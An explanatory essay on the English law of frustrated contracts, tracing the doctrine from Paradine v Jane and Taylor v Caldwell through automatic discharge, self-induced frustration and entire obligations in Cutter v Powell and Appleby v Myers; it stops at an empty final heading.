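# Automatic discharge of frustrated contracts and the rule that the loss lies where it falls

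## How English law came to excuse an impossible promise: Taylor v Caldwell

In English law, a contract is frustrated when a later event that is neither party's fault makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. The event discharges the contract, ending both parties' duties to perform in future, and neither owes damages for failing to perform them. Discharge does not undo what they did before the event. Lawyers usually trace the doctrine of frustration to *Taylor v Caldwell*, which the Queen's Bench decided on 6 May 1863. The case concerned a London music hall that burned down six days before the first of four concerts due to be held there.

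Ending the future duties leaves open what happens to money already paid or spent. One party may hold a deposit, or may have printed posters for a concert that won't take place. For some forty years, until 1942, English judges mostly applied the rule that the loss lies where it falls, under which each party keeps what it holds and bears what it has spent or paid. Courts treated that rule as following from *Taylor v Caldwell*, but it's doubtful that it does. Separating the claims that can arise from a contract helps to show why.

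### Four claims

A contract is, in the ordinary case, an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. Each side gives or promises something in return for what the other gives or promises, and lawyers call that return consideration. Suppose a joiner promises to build a bookcase and a customer promises £1,000 for it. Depending on what goes wrong, one of them might bring any of these claims:

- Damages for breach. The joiner has no excuse and never delivers. The customer claims compensation for the loss, which can include money wasted in reliance on the joiner's promise.
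- A debt under the contract. The joiner delivers and the customer doesn't pay. The joiner claims the agreed £1,000 and has no need to prove any loss.
- The return of money paid. The customer paid £300 in advance and received nothing. The complaint here is that the money bought nothing, and it can stand even if the joiner did no wrong.
- Payment for work done. The job stops with the bookcase half built. The joiner wants a fair sum for the half, although the parties never put a price on half a bookcase.

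Claims for damages and debt enforce the contract. Claims for the return of money, and most claims for the value of work rather than its agreed price, belong to restitution, which requires giving back a benefit received rather than compensating a loss. An excuse for not performing defeats the claim for damages. Whether it affects the other claims is a separate question, and much of the later trouble came from treating these questions as one.

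### The rule before 1863

English courts started from a severe position on unqualified promises. The usual authority was the King's Bench's *Paradine v. Jane*, decided in 1647. A landlord, Paradine, sued his tenant, Jane, for three years' rent. Jane pleaded that Prince Rupert, a German-born enemy of the king, had invaded with a hostile army, thrown him off the land and kept him off it, so that he could take no profits from it. (Rupert was in fact the nephew of Charles I and commanded the royal armies in the Civil War, so the description is an odd one.)

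The court gave judgment for the landlord, partly for two narrow reasons. Jane had offered no defence for one quarter's rent, and he had not alleged that all the soldiers were foreigners, so he might have been able to sue any who were English. But the judges also held that he would have owed the rent even if every soldier had been an alien enemy, and the case became famous for the distinction they drew. A person who cannot perform a duty imposed by the general law is excused if he is not at fault, but a person who creates a duty by his own contract must perform it despite any accident, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". Under the general law, for example, a tenant is not liable if a storm destroys the house, but a tenant who has promised to repair it must rebuild even after a lightning strike. The judges also thought this fair, because a tenant who takes the windfalls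 of the land should bear the risk of losses rather than put the whole burden on the landlord.

Later lawyers cited *Paradine v. Jane* for absolute liability in contract, the rule that a party must perform or pay damages whatever happens after the promise. The case is a slightly awkward authority for that rule, because Jane had promised to pay money, and an army camped on his fields did not make payment impossible. The army deprived him of what he was paying for. Catharine MacMillan (2008), in *Taylor v Caldwell (1863)*, a chapter of Charles Mitchell and Paul Mitchell's collection *Landmark Cases in the Law of Contract*, shows how far courts took the rule in shipping. A party who had undertaken to load and unload a ship within a fixed time was liable even when the Thames froze or infectious disease broke out at the port.

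The rule could reasonably be defended on the ground that the parties knew about it. A merchant who feared ice or embargoes could insure or, as merchants often did, write an exception into the contract. Courts also recognised some established excuses, but kept them narrow. A contract ended if a new British statute made its performance illegal. A dead man's executors did not have to perform services that only he could have given. A person looking after someone else's goods was generally not liable if the goods perished through no fault of his own.

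### The hall and the fire

The Surrey Music Hall stood in pleasure gardens in Newington, just south of London. It had opened in 1856, held about 10,000 people and had never made money for long. By 1861 Caldwell and Bishop held the lease and were trying to revive it. On 27 May they signed an agreement with two promoters, Taylor and Lewis, and the law report of *Taylor v. Caldwell* prints it in full. Taylor and Lewis were to have the gardens and hall on four Mondays (17 June, 15 July, 5 August and 19 August) for "a series of four grand concerts" with day and night fêtes. They would pay £100 for each day, by crossed cheque that evening, and keep all the entrance money. Caldwell and Bishop would supply a band of 35 to 40 players, fireworks, a wizard, tightrope acts and boats on the lake, among other things. Taylor and Lewis would supply the singers, including the tenor Sims Reeves, "God's will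 permitting".

On 11 June the hall burned down. According to MacMillan, plumbers mending the roof had gone to dinner and left a fire they thought was safe, and the whole building was destroyed within three hours. Just after the fire engines left, the gardens' band began playing, and a notice invited the public in for a shilling.

Taylor and Lewis sued for breach of contract, claiming the money they had wasted on printing advertisements, on advertising, and on other preparations. This is reliance expenditure, money or work that a party spends in order to perform or to use the other's performance. The law report gives no figure for it, but MacMillan puts the claim at £58, a little over half the price of a single day's hire. They did not claim the profits that the concerts might have made, which would have been hard to prove and, on MacMillan's reading of the thin advertisements, perhaps not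 large.

At the trial in December 1861, Caldwell and Bishop appear to have argued that they had been ready all along to provide the gardens, the orchestra and the ruined hall for the agreed price. They also alleged that, by a custom of the entertainment trade, an accidental fire ended such an agreement. They failed to prove the custom, and Taylor and Lewis won the verdict, but Caldwell and Bishop had leave to take the point of law to the full court.

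In January 1863, counsel for the promoters relied on *Paradine v. Jane*. Counsel for the owners had little answer to it. He argued that the agreement was really a lease, and that the words "God's will permitting" applied to all of it, not just to the attendance of Sims Reeves, who was notorious for not turning up. MacMillan thinks the promoters should have won on the law as it stood. The owners had promised a hall without making an exception for fire, and a fire started by human carelessness was not an act of God.

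### Blackburn J's steps

Blackburn J, giving the judgment of the whole court, decided for the owners on a ground that neither side seems to have argued.

Blackburn J first found that the agreement was not a lease, because the owners were to keep possession throughout. It only gave permission to use the place on four days, though he thought this made no difference to the outcome. He then read the agreement as a whole and found that a hall fit for concerts was essential to it. The gardens had survived the fire, but the kind of entertainments the parties had in mind could not be held there without the hall. On the evidence, the fire was nobody's fault. The question, as he put it, was whether "the loss which the plaintiffs have sustained is to fall upon the defendants". The parties had plainly never thought about a fire and had written nothing about one, so the court had to answer the question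 by applying general rules of law.

Blackburn J accepted the older rule that a person who makes a positive contract to do something lawful must do it or pay damages, even when unforeseen accidents have made it impossible. But he held that the rule covers only a promise that is "positive and absolute", and that a promise can be subject to an unwritten condition. Such a condition arises where the parties must have known from the beginning that performance depended on some particular thing still existing when the time came, and so contracted on the footing that it would. Unless one of them guaranteed its existence, the contract carries an implied condition that the parties are excused if the thing perishes before any breach and without the fault of the party who was to perform. An owner who set fire to his own hall, or who had warranted that it would be standing, would therefore still have to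 pay.

Blackburn J implied such a condition because he thought people making contracts of this sort would agree to it "if it were brought to their minds". He then set out to show that judges had been implying similar conditions for centuries without quite saying so.

He began with Roman law, which he said was not authority in an English court but helped in finding the principle. If a man promises to hand over the slave Stichus on a certain day and Stichus dies first, the promisor is not liable. The French jurist Pothier had generalised this to any obligation to deliver a specific thing. From English law he took contracts for personal service. If an author dies before finishing a book, his executors are not liable, and a painter who goes blind may be excused. The same applies when someone other than the promisor dies. A father who guarantees that his apprenticed son will serve seven years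 is surely not liable if the boy dies in the third, though the deed contains no such exception. He then turned to sales of specific goods that perish before delivery, and lastly to bailment, where one person holds another's property and must return it. In a case of 1628, the court excused a man who had promised to return a horse on request, because the horse had sickened and died before anyone asked for it.

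No one in these examples had qualified the promise in words. Blackburn J concluded that the hall was like the horse. The hall had ceased to exist without fault on either side, so "both parties are excused", the promoters from taking and paying for the gardens and the owners from providing them.

The analogies show that a person need not deliver what no longer exists, but they give much weaker support to the conclusion that the other side need not pay. In Blackburn J's own example of the sale of goods, a buyer who already owns the goods when they perish must still pay the full price. The Roman texts leave a similar gap. MacMillan reports the criticism of the Roman lawyer W. W. Buckland, writing in 1932–33, that the passages about slaves concern one-sided promises, where an accident releases only the person whose own performance it prevents. A Roman hirer would have escaped paying on a different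 ground, that good faith does not require anyone to pay for a service he has not had. *Taylor v. Caldwell* contains no equivalent reason for excusing payment.

### What nobody asked the court to decide

The only claim in the case was for damages. The first £100 was not due until the evening of 17 June, so the owners had no debt to sue for when the hall burned on 11 June. The terms did not require a deposit, and it seems safe to infer that the promoters had paid nothing in advance and so had nothing to recover. Neither side claimed the value of work done for the other.

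So when Blackburn J held that the owners were not in breach, the promoters were left to bear their £58 loss. He laid down no general rule about who bears losses when a contract ends early. He decided only that the promoters could not recover this loss from the owners for breach of contract, and no other ground for recovery was before him. Yet in one of the cases he cited, *Rugg v Minett* (1809), some turpentine had perished before delivery, and the sellers had to refund the price of the lots that did not yet belong to the buyer. Blackburn J cited the case to support excusing the seller and drew no conclusion from the refund.

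The decision left each party to bear its own loss. MacMillan describes this as sharing the loss instead of placing it all on one party, which is loosely true because the owners had probably spent money on the bands and certainly lost the hire of the hall. But nobody measured the two losses or divided them, and as MacMillan says, there is no way now of telling whether the result was just. The owners' position is also unclear, because she calls the hall fully insured at one point but elsewhere finds only hints of insurance money, and the policy may have been their landlord's.

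Contemporaries did not think the case had changed much. *The Jurist* summarised it briefly, and *The Law Times*, which had reported the argument, never reported the judgment.

### Three explanations of the excuse

Later lawyers accepted the result but disagreed about the reason for it. Blackburn J gave the oldest explanation, that the contract contained an implied term. On this view, the parties did not write the condition but would have, so the court is carrying out their intention. In 1916 Lord Loreburn still thought the courts had essentially acted on this principle.

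The intention looks invented, and the facts of *Taylor v. Caldwell* fit the theory very badly. Blackburn J himself said that the parties had never thought of a fire. If everyone in the business would naturally have agreed that a fire ended the contract, one would expect the owners to have had some success in proving a trade custom to that effect, but they had none. MacMillan adds that anyone who knew the existing law would have expected one side or the other to bear the whole risk.

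A second explanation drops the fiction and treats the excuse as an exception that judges impose. This view had support before the hall burned. In *Hall v Wright* (1859) a woman sued her fiancé for refusing to marry her. He answered that he had fallen gravely ill since the engagement and that marriage would endanger his life. The appeal judges split four to three in her favour, largely over whether to imply a condition of health. Pollock CB, dissenting, acknowledged that implying one amounted to creating a legal exception. MacMillan thinks it plausible that Blackburn J was reopening that argument four years later. Blackburn J's wording allows either reading, because he appealed to what the parties would have wanted but also wrote that the excuse is "by law implied".

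The third explanation came to prevail with *Davis Contractors v Fareham UDC* (1956), in which the House of Lords refused to release builders whose costs had risen. Lord Reid held that a contract was at an end if, properly interpreted, it was not wide enough to apply to the new situation. Lord Radcliffe asked whether the new circumstances would make performance radically different from what the party had undertaken. The builders' job was harder than they expected, but in Lord Reid's words "it never became a job of a different kind". This test better fits cases in which nothing has perished, such as *Krell v Henry* (1903), about rooms hired to watch a coronation procession that did not take place on the planned days.

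All three give the same result for a burnt-out concert hall but differ on what happens to the money, because each relies on a different source for an answer when the parties have written none.

If the excuse is an implied term, it depends on what the court imagines the parties would have agreed, so the court should also be able to ask what they would have agreed about a deposit. Counsel for both sides argued this way in the House of Lords in *Fibrosa Spolka Akcyjna v. Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour, Ld* (1943), where a Polish company wanted back £1,000 it had paid towards machinery that the war had made undeliverable. The buyer's counsel said that any implied term had to be reasonable, and that it would be unreasonable to let the makers keep the money when they had lost nothing on the goods. The makers' counsel said that the implied condition, written out in full, would excuse both sides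 from further performance and would contain no promise to repay, whatever the makers had already spent. The parties could have agreed to either term, and asking what they would have wanted gives no obvious way to choose between them. This seems a serious weakness in the theory once money has changed hands.

If judges imposed the excuse as an exception, then judges or Parliament must also decide who bears the financial loss. They can't justify that decision by what the parties supposedly wanted, and they have to defend whatever rule they adopt, including one that leaves the loss where it falls.

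On the radical-change view, the court interprets the contract only to find out which circumstances it covers. Outside those circumstances, the court infers nothing from the parties' silence, and the natural source of an answer about money is the general law, including restitution. In practice this is close to the second explanation. Under all three explanations an express clause comes first, so parties who have written down who keeps the deposit will normally get what they wrote.

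### The four matters that a stop raises

Blackburn J's conclusion settled one question. A contract that stops partway can raise three more. Small changes to the facts of 1861 illustrate them.

1. Future duties. The owners no longer had to open the hall on 17 June and the promoters no longer had to pay that evening. The fire ended these duties for both sides, and, as the Privy Council later held in *Hirji Mulji v Cheong Yue Steamship Co* (1926), such an event does this by itself, without either party choosing it.
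2. Debts already due. Suppose the hall had burned on 18 June, after the first concert, with the promoters' cheque for the night before still unwritten. That £100 would be an accrued right, one that arose before the contract ended. An excuse from future performance does not obviously cancel it.
3. Money already paid. Suppose instead that the promoters had handed over £100 on signing. This would be a prepayment, money paid before the performance it is meant to buy. Excusing them from paying any more leaves open whether the owners must give the £100 back.
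4. Work or expense already incurred. This one needs no supposing. The promoters had their £58 of advertising and preparation, and the owners had whatever they had spent on bands and repairs. The promoters could hope to pass their expense on only through damages, and that claim had failed. Restitution would not obviously have helped them either, since posters for a concert in a burnt hall had given the owners very little to hand back.

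## How a frustrated contract ends automatically

The fire at the Surrey Music Hall released both sides without either having to give notice or make a choice. Lawyers call this automatic discharge because the event itself ends the contract.

When a sudden event frustrates a contract, the contract ends at that moment. If the hall burns down on 11 June, the owners no longer have to provide it and the promoters owe no further hire, even if the promoters are abroad and don't hear about the fire for a week. If one of them sues a year later, the judge decides whether the event was serious enough and, if it was, declares that the contract had already ended on 11 June. At common law, the judge can't instead cut the price or suspend the contract until someone rebuilds the hall.

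When a contract is frustrated by delay, its end is harder to date, because a ship stuck in port may leave tomorrow or next year. Courts date the end from when an informed observer would have concluded that the interruption would probably last too long, and they try to avoid hindsight. In *Bank Line Ltd v Arthur Capel and Co*, a wartime shipping case in the House of Lords, Lord Sumner thought that the parties' rights should not be left uncertain until later events settled them.

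The threshold for frustration is high. In *Edwinton Commercial Corp v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage Towage* (2007), the salvage company Tsavliris had hired a tanker for up to 20 days to help with an oil spill off Karachi, and the port authority would not let the tanker leave. Tsavliris argued that the charter had ended in October, once it was clear that only litigation would free it. By then the tanker had been delayed for five weeks, and at least another four to six were likely. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a radical enough change, although the delay was much longer than the hire period.

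### Breach leaves a choice

By contrast, if one party breaches a contract by announcing that it will not perform, which lawyers call repudiation, the contract continues until the other party accepts that it is over. As Viscount Simon, the Lord Chancellor, said in the House of Lords case *Heyman v. Darwins, Ld* (1942), "It takes two to end it". The innocent party can accept the repudiation and sue for damages at once, or hold the other side to the contract and keep offering to perform.

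A party who keeps a contract alive after the other side refuses to perform risks losing its claim if the contract is then frustrated. Viscount Simon's example was *Avery v Bowden* (1855), in which a charterer said that he had no cargo for a ship waiting at Odessa. The captain stayed and kept asking for one. Then the Crimean War broke out and made loading illegal. This ended the contract for both sides, whatever the shipowner would have chosen, and he lost his claim because he had never accepted the charterer's refusal.

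The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, relied on this contrast in *Hirji Mulji v Cheong Yue Steamship Co* (1926). In November 1916 the Cheong Yue company agreed to charter its ship, the *Singaporean*, to Hirji Mulji and others for ten months from 1 March 1917. Before that date the government requisitioned the ship. The shipowners expected to get it back soon and asked whether the charterers would take it when it was free, and the charterers said they would. But the government kept the ship until February 1919, more than a year after the ten months would have ended, and by then the charterers no longer wanted it.

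The shipowners went to arbitration under a clause in the charter and won damages. They then sued to enforce the award and succeeded in the lower courts. Their best argument was that the charterers had known about the requisition and could have cancelled the contract in 1917, but had chosen to continue with it and promised to wait.

Lord Sumner, giving the Privy Council's judgment, held that the charterers had never had such a choice. The victim of a breach has a right to end the contract and may give up that right, but frustration does not depend on what the parties intend or believe, or even on whether they know about the event. The requisition had ended the charter long before the ship came back, so the charterers could not have broken it in 1919. Their willingness to wait might be some evidence of how long people in the trade expected the requisition to last, but it could not revive the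 charter. The parties would have needed to make a new contract, and the shipowners were relying on the old one.

The rule applied equally to the shipowners, though the result seems hard on them because they had received a direct answer to their question. If hire rates had doubled by 1919, they could have refused to hand over the ship at the 1916 price, whatever they had said about wanting the charter to continue.

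### Bingham LJ's five propositions

English lawyers now usually start from a later summary. In the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V* (1990), a dispute about carrying an oil rig that is better known as *The Super Servant Two*, Bingham LJ drew five propositions from the older cases:

1. Courts developed frustration to soften the common law's insistence on literal performance of absolute promises, where holding a party to the letter after a significant change of circumstances would be unjust.
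2. Because frustration ends the contract and releases the parties from further liability under it, courts must keep it within very narrow limits.
3. Frustration ends the contract at once and automatically.
4. The party relying on it must not have caused the event by its own act or choice. The cause has to come from outside.
5. The event must occur without blame or fault on that party's side.

The third proposition helps explain the second. A judge who finds frustration cannot offer a partial remedy, so a lower threshold would end many contracts that the parties could still have performed at some extra cost.

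### What the ending leaves in place

Frustration discharges a contract only from the time of the frustrating event, and the contract was valid until then. If a contract is frustrated in June, a party can still claim damages for a delivery that was late in May, and a debt that fell due in May remains an accrued right. When a contract is avoided, by contrast, the law treats it as never having bound the parties. If a seller lies about a horse and the buyer has the sale set aside for fraud, the seller returns the price and the buyer returns the horse.

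Whether prepayments must be repaid is a separate question, although Lord Wright later argued in *Fibrosa*, a House of Lords case, that a duty to repay them could also arise automatically.

Lord Sumner took the ending of a frustrated contract literally, and this caused trouble over arbitration clauses. In *Hirji Mulji* he held that the shipowners' award was worthless because the arbitrator had no authority to make it. The arbitrator's authority came from a clause in the charter, and the charter no longer existed when the dispute arose in 1919. On this reasoning, an arbitrator's authority to decide whether a contract has ended depends on the answer. If he finds that the contract survived and a court later disagrees, he never had any authority.

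Sixteen years later, *Heyman v. Darwins* involved a similar argument about breach. Darwins, a Sheffield steelmaker, had appointed a New York firm as its selling agents for at least three years from April 1938. The agreement required any dispute "in respect of" it to go to arbitration. Darwins began to hold back money owed to the agents as a reserve against customers' complaints, and the agents sued, alleging repudiation. Darwins asked for arbitration. The agents replied that the contract was over and that the arbitration clause had ended too.

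The House of Lords unanimously sent the dispute to arbitration. Lord Macmillan reasoned that an arbitration clause differs from the other terms because it sets out how the parties will settle their disputes, rather than what each must do for the other, and that it is most useful when performance has broken down. Viscount Simon said more generally that when people say a contract has ended, they mean that its performance has. Lord Porter applied this to frustration, saying that "The contract is not frustrated" and that only its future performance is.

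That undermined most of Lord Sumner's reasoning about the clause, but *Heyman* did not formally overrule him. The case concerned breach, so the judges' remarks on frustration were not strictly part of the decision. Viscount Simon thought that a widely drawn clause would ordinarily cover a dispute about frustration, and Lord Porter would have refused to follow *Hirji Mulji* on the point. Lord Wright leaned the same way but called the question open. Lord Macmillan, with whom Lord Russell agreed, expressed no final view. Section 7 of the Arbitration Act 1996 now provides that, unless the parties agree otherwise, an arbitration agreement does not become ineffective just because the contract containing it has.

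This did not weaken Lord Sumner's account of automatic discharge, which Viscount Simon called "a pronouncement of the highest authority". *Heyman* adds that some terms outlast the duty to perform, because the parties wrote them for use after things had gone wrong, while other terms lapse. Lord Porter contrasted the arbitration clause with a promise not to compete. In *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), an employer that had wrongfully dismissed its manager could no longer enforce such a promise against him.

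### Events that a party brings about

An event doesn't discharge a party who caused it. The leading authority is the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), an appeal from Canada. Maritime National Fish operated five trawlers, one of which, the *St. Cuthbert*, it had hired from Ocean Trawlers for $590.97 a month. All five used a kind of net that Canadian law allowed only under licence. In April 1933 the fisheries ministry offered the company three licences and asked it to choose the boats. It chose three boats other than the *St. Cuthbert*. On 1 May it told Ocean Trawlers that the *St. Cuthbert* was ready for collection and that the hire contract was over.

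The trial judge accepted this. He seems to have thought that the licensing law had changed after the parties made their contract. In fact, they had renewed the contract in July 1932, with the hire cut by 25 per cent, and they knew about the law when they did so. The Supreme Court of the province reversed him. It held that the company had taken the risk of being refused a licence by renewing without a protective clause, and that it had caused the lack of a licence by choosing the other boats. The Privy Council thought the second reason enough. The company could have got a licence for the *St. Cuthbert* by asking for one, so it owed six months' hire, about $3,500.

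*The Super Servant Two* extended this to a much more sympathetic case. Wijsmuller, a specialist carrier, agreed in July 1980 to bring Lauritzen's new drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea. The contract let it use either of two semi-submersible barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*, and it planned to use the second. On 29 January 1981, months before the rig was due for loading, *Super Servant Two* sank in the Zaire River while unloading another rig. Wijsmuller had already committed *Super Servant One* to other customers. On about 16 February it told Lauritzen that neither barge would come.

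The Court of Appeal had to assume that the sinking was nobody's fault, but it still held that the contract was not frustrated. Wijsmuller could have performed with *Super Servant One* and had preferred other customers. This mattered largely because frustration ends a contract immediately and automatically. If the sinking had frustrated the contract, the contract would have ended on 29 January, when the barge sank. But performance was still possible that day. Wijsmuller ruled it out through a business decision that it announced more than two weeks later, and a contract that ends because of one party's decision does not end automatically.

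The court also held that if Wijsmuller had sunk the barge through negligence, the claim of frustration would fail for that reason too, even if Wijsmuller had not intended to escape the contract.

Guenter Treitel, who wrote a leading textbook on contract law, criticised the decision. In the trawler case, nothing suggested that licensing the *St. Cuthbert* would have forced the company to break another contract. Wijsmuller had seven voyages planned for *Super Servant Two* when it sank on the third, and the one remaining barge could hardly do the work of two. Wijsmuller was bound to let down some of its customers through no fault of its own, yet on the court's reasoning each of them could say that it had chosen to let them down.

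This objection is strong as a matter of fairness. But if the sinking discharged one of the contracts by itself, a court needs some way to say which one, without letting the carrier pick. The carrier also had some choice, since *Super Servant One* did take over one of the lost barge's cargoes. English judges prefer to reply that a carrier can deal with this risk in the contract, as Wijsmuller had tried to do.

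### Who has to prove fault

Sometimes nobody can find out what caused the event. The ship *Kingswood* had reached Port Pirie in South Australia to load a cargo when an auxiliary boiler exploded. Both sides agreed that the repairs would take long enough to defeat the purpose of the voyage. The charterers claimed damages for the failure to load, and the shipowners pleaded frustration. The arbitrator found the explosion unprecedented and could not determine its cause, so the outcome depended on whether the charterers had to prove that the shipowners were at fault or the shipowners had to prove that they were not.

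In 1940 Atkinson J decided for the shipowners in the King's Bench Division. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that owners who wanted to be excused had to show they were not to blame. In May 1941 the House of Lords restored his decision in *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line, Limited v. Imperial Smelting Corporation, Limited* (1941), holding that a party that says the other caused the frustrating event must prove it.

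The judges relied on the old maxim that whoever asserts something must prove it, but the practical argument is better. Viscount Simon imagined a ship that vanishes in a storm. Her owners could never prove that everyone on board had navigated properly, so under the Court of Appeal's rule they would lose every such case. The opposite rule also has a drawback. The charterers knew far less about the *Kingswood*'s boilers than her owners did, and careless owners may escape liability because an explosion destroyed the evidence.

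The party claiming frustration still has to prove the frustrating event itself, which Tsavliris failed to do. The House of Lords did not settle how much fault prevents a party from relying on frustration. Lord Russell raised the example of a singer who sits in a draught and loses her voice, but did not decide it.

### Clauses that cover the event

Frustration applies only where the contract does not provide for the event. Viscount Simon said in *Joseph Constantine* that an event cannot discharge parties whose express terms bind them to perform even if it happens. Courts read such terms quite narrowly. In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr & Co* (1918), builders had six years to construct a reservoir, and a clause entitled them to extra time for delays, however caused. The House of Lords held that the clause did not cover a wartime government order that stopped the work indefinitely.

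Clause 17 of the contract in *The Super Servant Two* let Wijsmuller cancel because of events such as wars, canal closures and "perils or danger and accidents of the sea". The trial judge held that Wijsmuller could use the clause if the barge had sunk without negligence, and Lauritzen did not appeal on that point. So the same innocent sinking gave Wijsmuller no excuse at common law but a good one under its own contract. A journal note on the case, *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, accordingly stresses the practical value of a well-drafted clause. ("Force majeure" is the usual name for clauses that excuse performance after outside events.)

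Wijsmuller argued that the clause also covered negligent sinkings. Bingham LJ disagreed, because nearly all the listed events were beyond a carrier's control. He also doubted that the parties had meant to let Wijsmuller cancel without paying after negligently sinking its own barge, when Lauritzen would have owed 40 per cent of the price for cancelling.

Clause 17 also differed from frustration in how the contract ended, because it gave Wijsmuller a right to cancel that it could choose not to use. If Wijsmuller cancelled mid-voyage, it would leave the rig at a convenient port and keep the payments already due to it, and the parties would adjust the final instalment according to the distance sailed. The common law of frustration had no equivalent adjustment.

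### The case against an automatic ending

Commercial parties often seem to prefer an option to end the contract, and it isn't obvious that the common law should impose automatic discharge on those who have written no clause. In 1917 both sides in *Hirji Mulji* wanted to go ahead, yet the law may already have ended their charter. They could have made a new contract on the same terms, but people who don't know that their contract is over have no reason to make another. A new contract also wouldn't bind someone who had guaranteed the hire only under the old charter.

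The UNIDROIT Principles, a model code for international contracts drafted largely by academic lawyers, instead excuse a party from performing for as long as an outside obstacle reasonably justifies it. They also require that party to tell the other about the obstacle. The contract can therefore survive a temporary interruption, and both sides know their position.

The best defence of the English rule is that letting a party choose whether the contract ends would invite speculation. After a requisition, a charterer with that choice might wait to see where hire rates went, at the shipowner's expense. Automatic discharge prevents this when a hall burns down, because everyone can identify the day the contract ended. It is much less effective in a delay case, because the parties have to guess whether the contract has already ended, and one that stops performing too early is itself in breach. Either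 party can also wait for the market to move and then argue for whichever date suits it.

The rule is also not entirely consistent about whether the parties' choices matter. In *F C Shepherd & Co v Jerrom* (1986), a court sent an apprentice to borstal, a prison for young offenders. His employer argued that the sentence had frustrated the apprenticeship. The apprentice replied that it could not have, because the sentence was his own fault. The Court of Appeal held that he could not rely on his own misconduct in this way. The employer could therefore rely on the sentence as a frustrating event, although the apprentice could not have done so. If frustration depends on who asserts it, it is hard to say that the event alone ends the contract.

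A frustrated contract can end without the parties noticing, so they may carry on working after it has ended. In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), a client lost mental capacity during her lawsuit and her solicitors went on acting for her. The hospital trust, which had to pay her legal costs, argued that her contract with the solicitors had ended when she lost capacity, so it owed nothing for their later work. The High Court rejected the argument, and the Court of Appeal agreed the following year. Her loss of capacity did not frustrate the contract, because a person appointed to manage her affairs could give the solicitors instructions.

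A person who keeps working after a contract has been frustrated can't claim the agreed price for the later work, but may be able to claim a reasonable sum in restitution. In *The Massalia* (1960), Pearson J held that the closing of the Suez Canal had frustrated a contract to carry iron ore from India to Genoa. The ship had gone round the Cape of Good Hope anyway, and he awarded her owners a reasonable payment for the longer voyage in place of the contract rate. The Court of Appeal decided in *The Eugenia* (1963) that he had been wrong to find frustration, since the longer route was only more expensive. His approach to payment remains useful where a contract has ended, but he awarded the owners payment because the charterers had received their ore. Someone whose later work benefited nobody would have a much weaker claim.

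## Half-finished work that no one has to pay for

Work done before a contract ended can be harder to claim for than work done afterwards, because the parties had agreed terms of payment and the worker may not have met them. If the price was due only on completion, English judges gave nothing to a worker whom an accident had stopped one day before finishing. Lawyers call this duty an entire obligation, meaning that the worker must complete all of it before any payment is due.

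### Cutter's thirty guineas

On 31 July 1793, at Kingston in Jamaica, Powell, the master of the *Governor Parry*, gave a sailor named Cutter a written promise of thirty guineas (£31 10s). The money was due ten days after the ship reached Liverpool, provided that Cutter served as second mate for the whole voyage. He died about seven weeks out, with about three weeks still to sail. His widow sued for payment for the work he had done, and all four King's Bench judges rejected her claim in *Cutter v Powell* (1795).

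Lord Kenyon, the Chief Justice, compared the promised sum with ordinary pay. A second mate usually earned £4 a month and the voyage usually took two months, so Cutter would ordinarily have made £8. Powell had offered him nearly four times as much. Lord Kenyon inferred that Cutter had agreed to take the larger sum if he performed the whole duty and nothing if he didn't, and he called the bargain "a kind of insurance". The phrase makes most sense if Cutter was the insurer, taking extra money to carry the risk that he wouldn't reach Liverpool.

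The widow's counsel argued for a quantum meruit, a reasonable sum for work on which the parties have set no price. At ordinary rates that would have been about £7. Ashhurst J replied that she could not abandon the written agreement when it suited her. The agreement made service for the whole voyage a condition precedent, something that had to happen before Powell owed anything. Ashhurst J accepted that Cutter was not to blame for failing to finish, but thought he had still not earned the wage. The excuse only protected his estate from a claim for damages for leaving his post.

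The judges had some doubts about this. Lord Kenyon said he would give up his opinion if merchants generally used such notes and understood them differently. Grose J had asked merchants in the City of London, who told him that a seaman had to complete the voyage, but their answers did not fully satisfy him. He also knew that the laws of Oleron, a medieval maritime code, let a sailor who fell ill and went ashore keep his full wages, less what others had spent on him. Powell may well have chosen his words to stop a mate deserting rather than to deal with a death at sea. But the widow could not prove any custom that covered the note, so the judges applied its terms.

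Lawrence J thought custom also explained why an ordinary servant hired for a year could claim wages for the months he had served, since everyone understood the hiring that way. Without such an understanding, the courts could be just as strict with workers on land. Lawrence J cited an older case about a man who collected rents for £100 a year. His employer died after nine months, and the court refused a claim for £75.

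### The fire on Myers's premises

For £459, Appleby's firm agreed to erect machinery, including an engine, on Myers's premises and to keep it in repair for two years. The work was almost complete when an accidental fire destroyed the building and everything in it. The firm sued for £419, according to LawTeacher's *Appleby v Myers Contract* (2019), a student essay that reproduces the 1867 appeal judgment in full.

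The Court of Common Pleas decided for the builders, holding that Myers had absolutely promised, or warranted, that his premises would stay fit for the work. On that reading, the fire put Myers in default although he had done nothing wrong, and the builders could claim the value of the work they had done.

The Exchequer Chamber unanimously reversed the decision. Blackburn J, giving the judgment, agreed that the builders could not work without the premises and that they would have had a claim if Myers had been at fault. But he found no warranty. The fire was "a misfortune equally affecting both parties", which excused both from continuing and gave neither a claim against the other. The concert promoters in *Taylor v Caldwell* had lost four years earlier for much the same reason.

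Bricks built into a wall belong to the owner of the house. The builders also argued that their materials had become Myers's property in the same way once they worked them into his building, and so were at his risk when it burned. Blackburn J doubted that much of the machinery had become Myers's, because the builders could have replaced any part of the engine they thought too weak with a stronger one without asking him.

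He also held that it made no difference who owned the materials. A bricklayer, tailor or shipwright can usually claim for the work he has done even if he never finishes, whether a fire stops him or he chooses not to go on. But a workman can agree to complete the whole job and take nothing until then, and Blackburn J thought that Appleby's firm had done so. He reasoned that if the fire had spared the building and damaged only some of the machinery, the firm would plainly have had to do that part again at its own expense, because it had promised working machinery for a fixed sum. The firm therefore carried the risk of accidents to its work until it finished.

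The last step is open to question, because a duty to replace damaged parts while the job can still go on doesn't obviously settle who should bear the loss when the customer's own building has been destroyed and nobody can finish. Cutter had at least been offered a high price for taking an all-or-nothing risk, and nothing in Blackburn J's judgment suggests that the £459 included a similar premium. Myers's best answer is that he had promised to pay for working machinery and never got any.

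### Why the builders could not claim outside the contract

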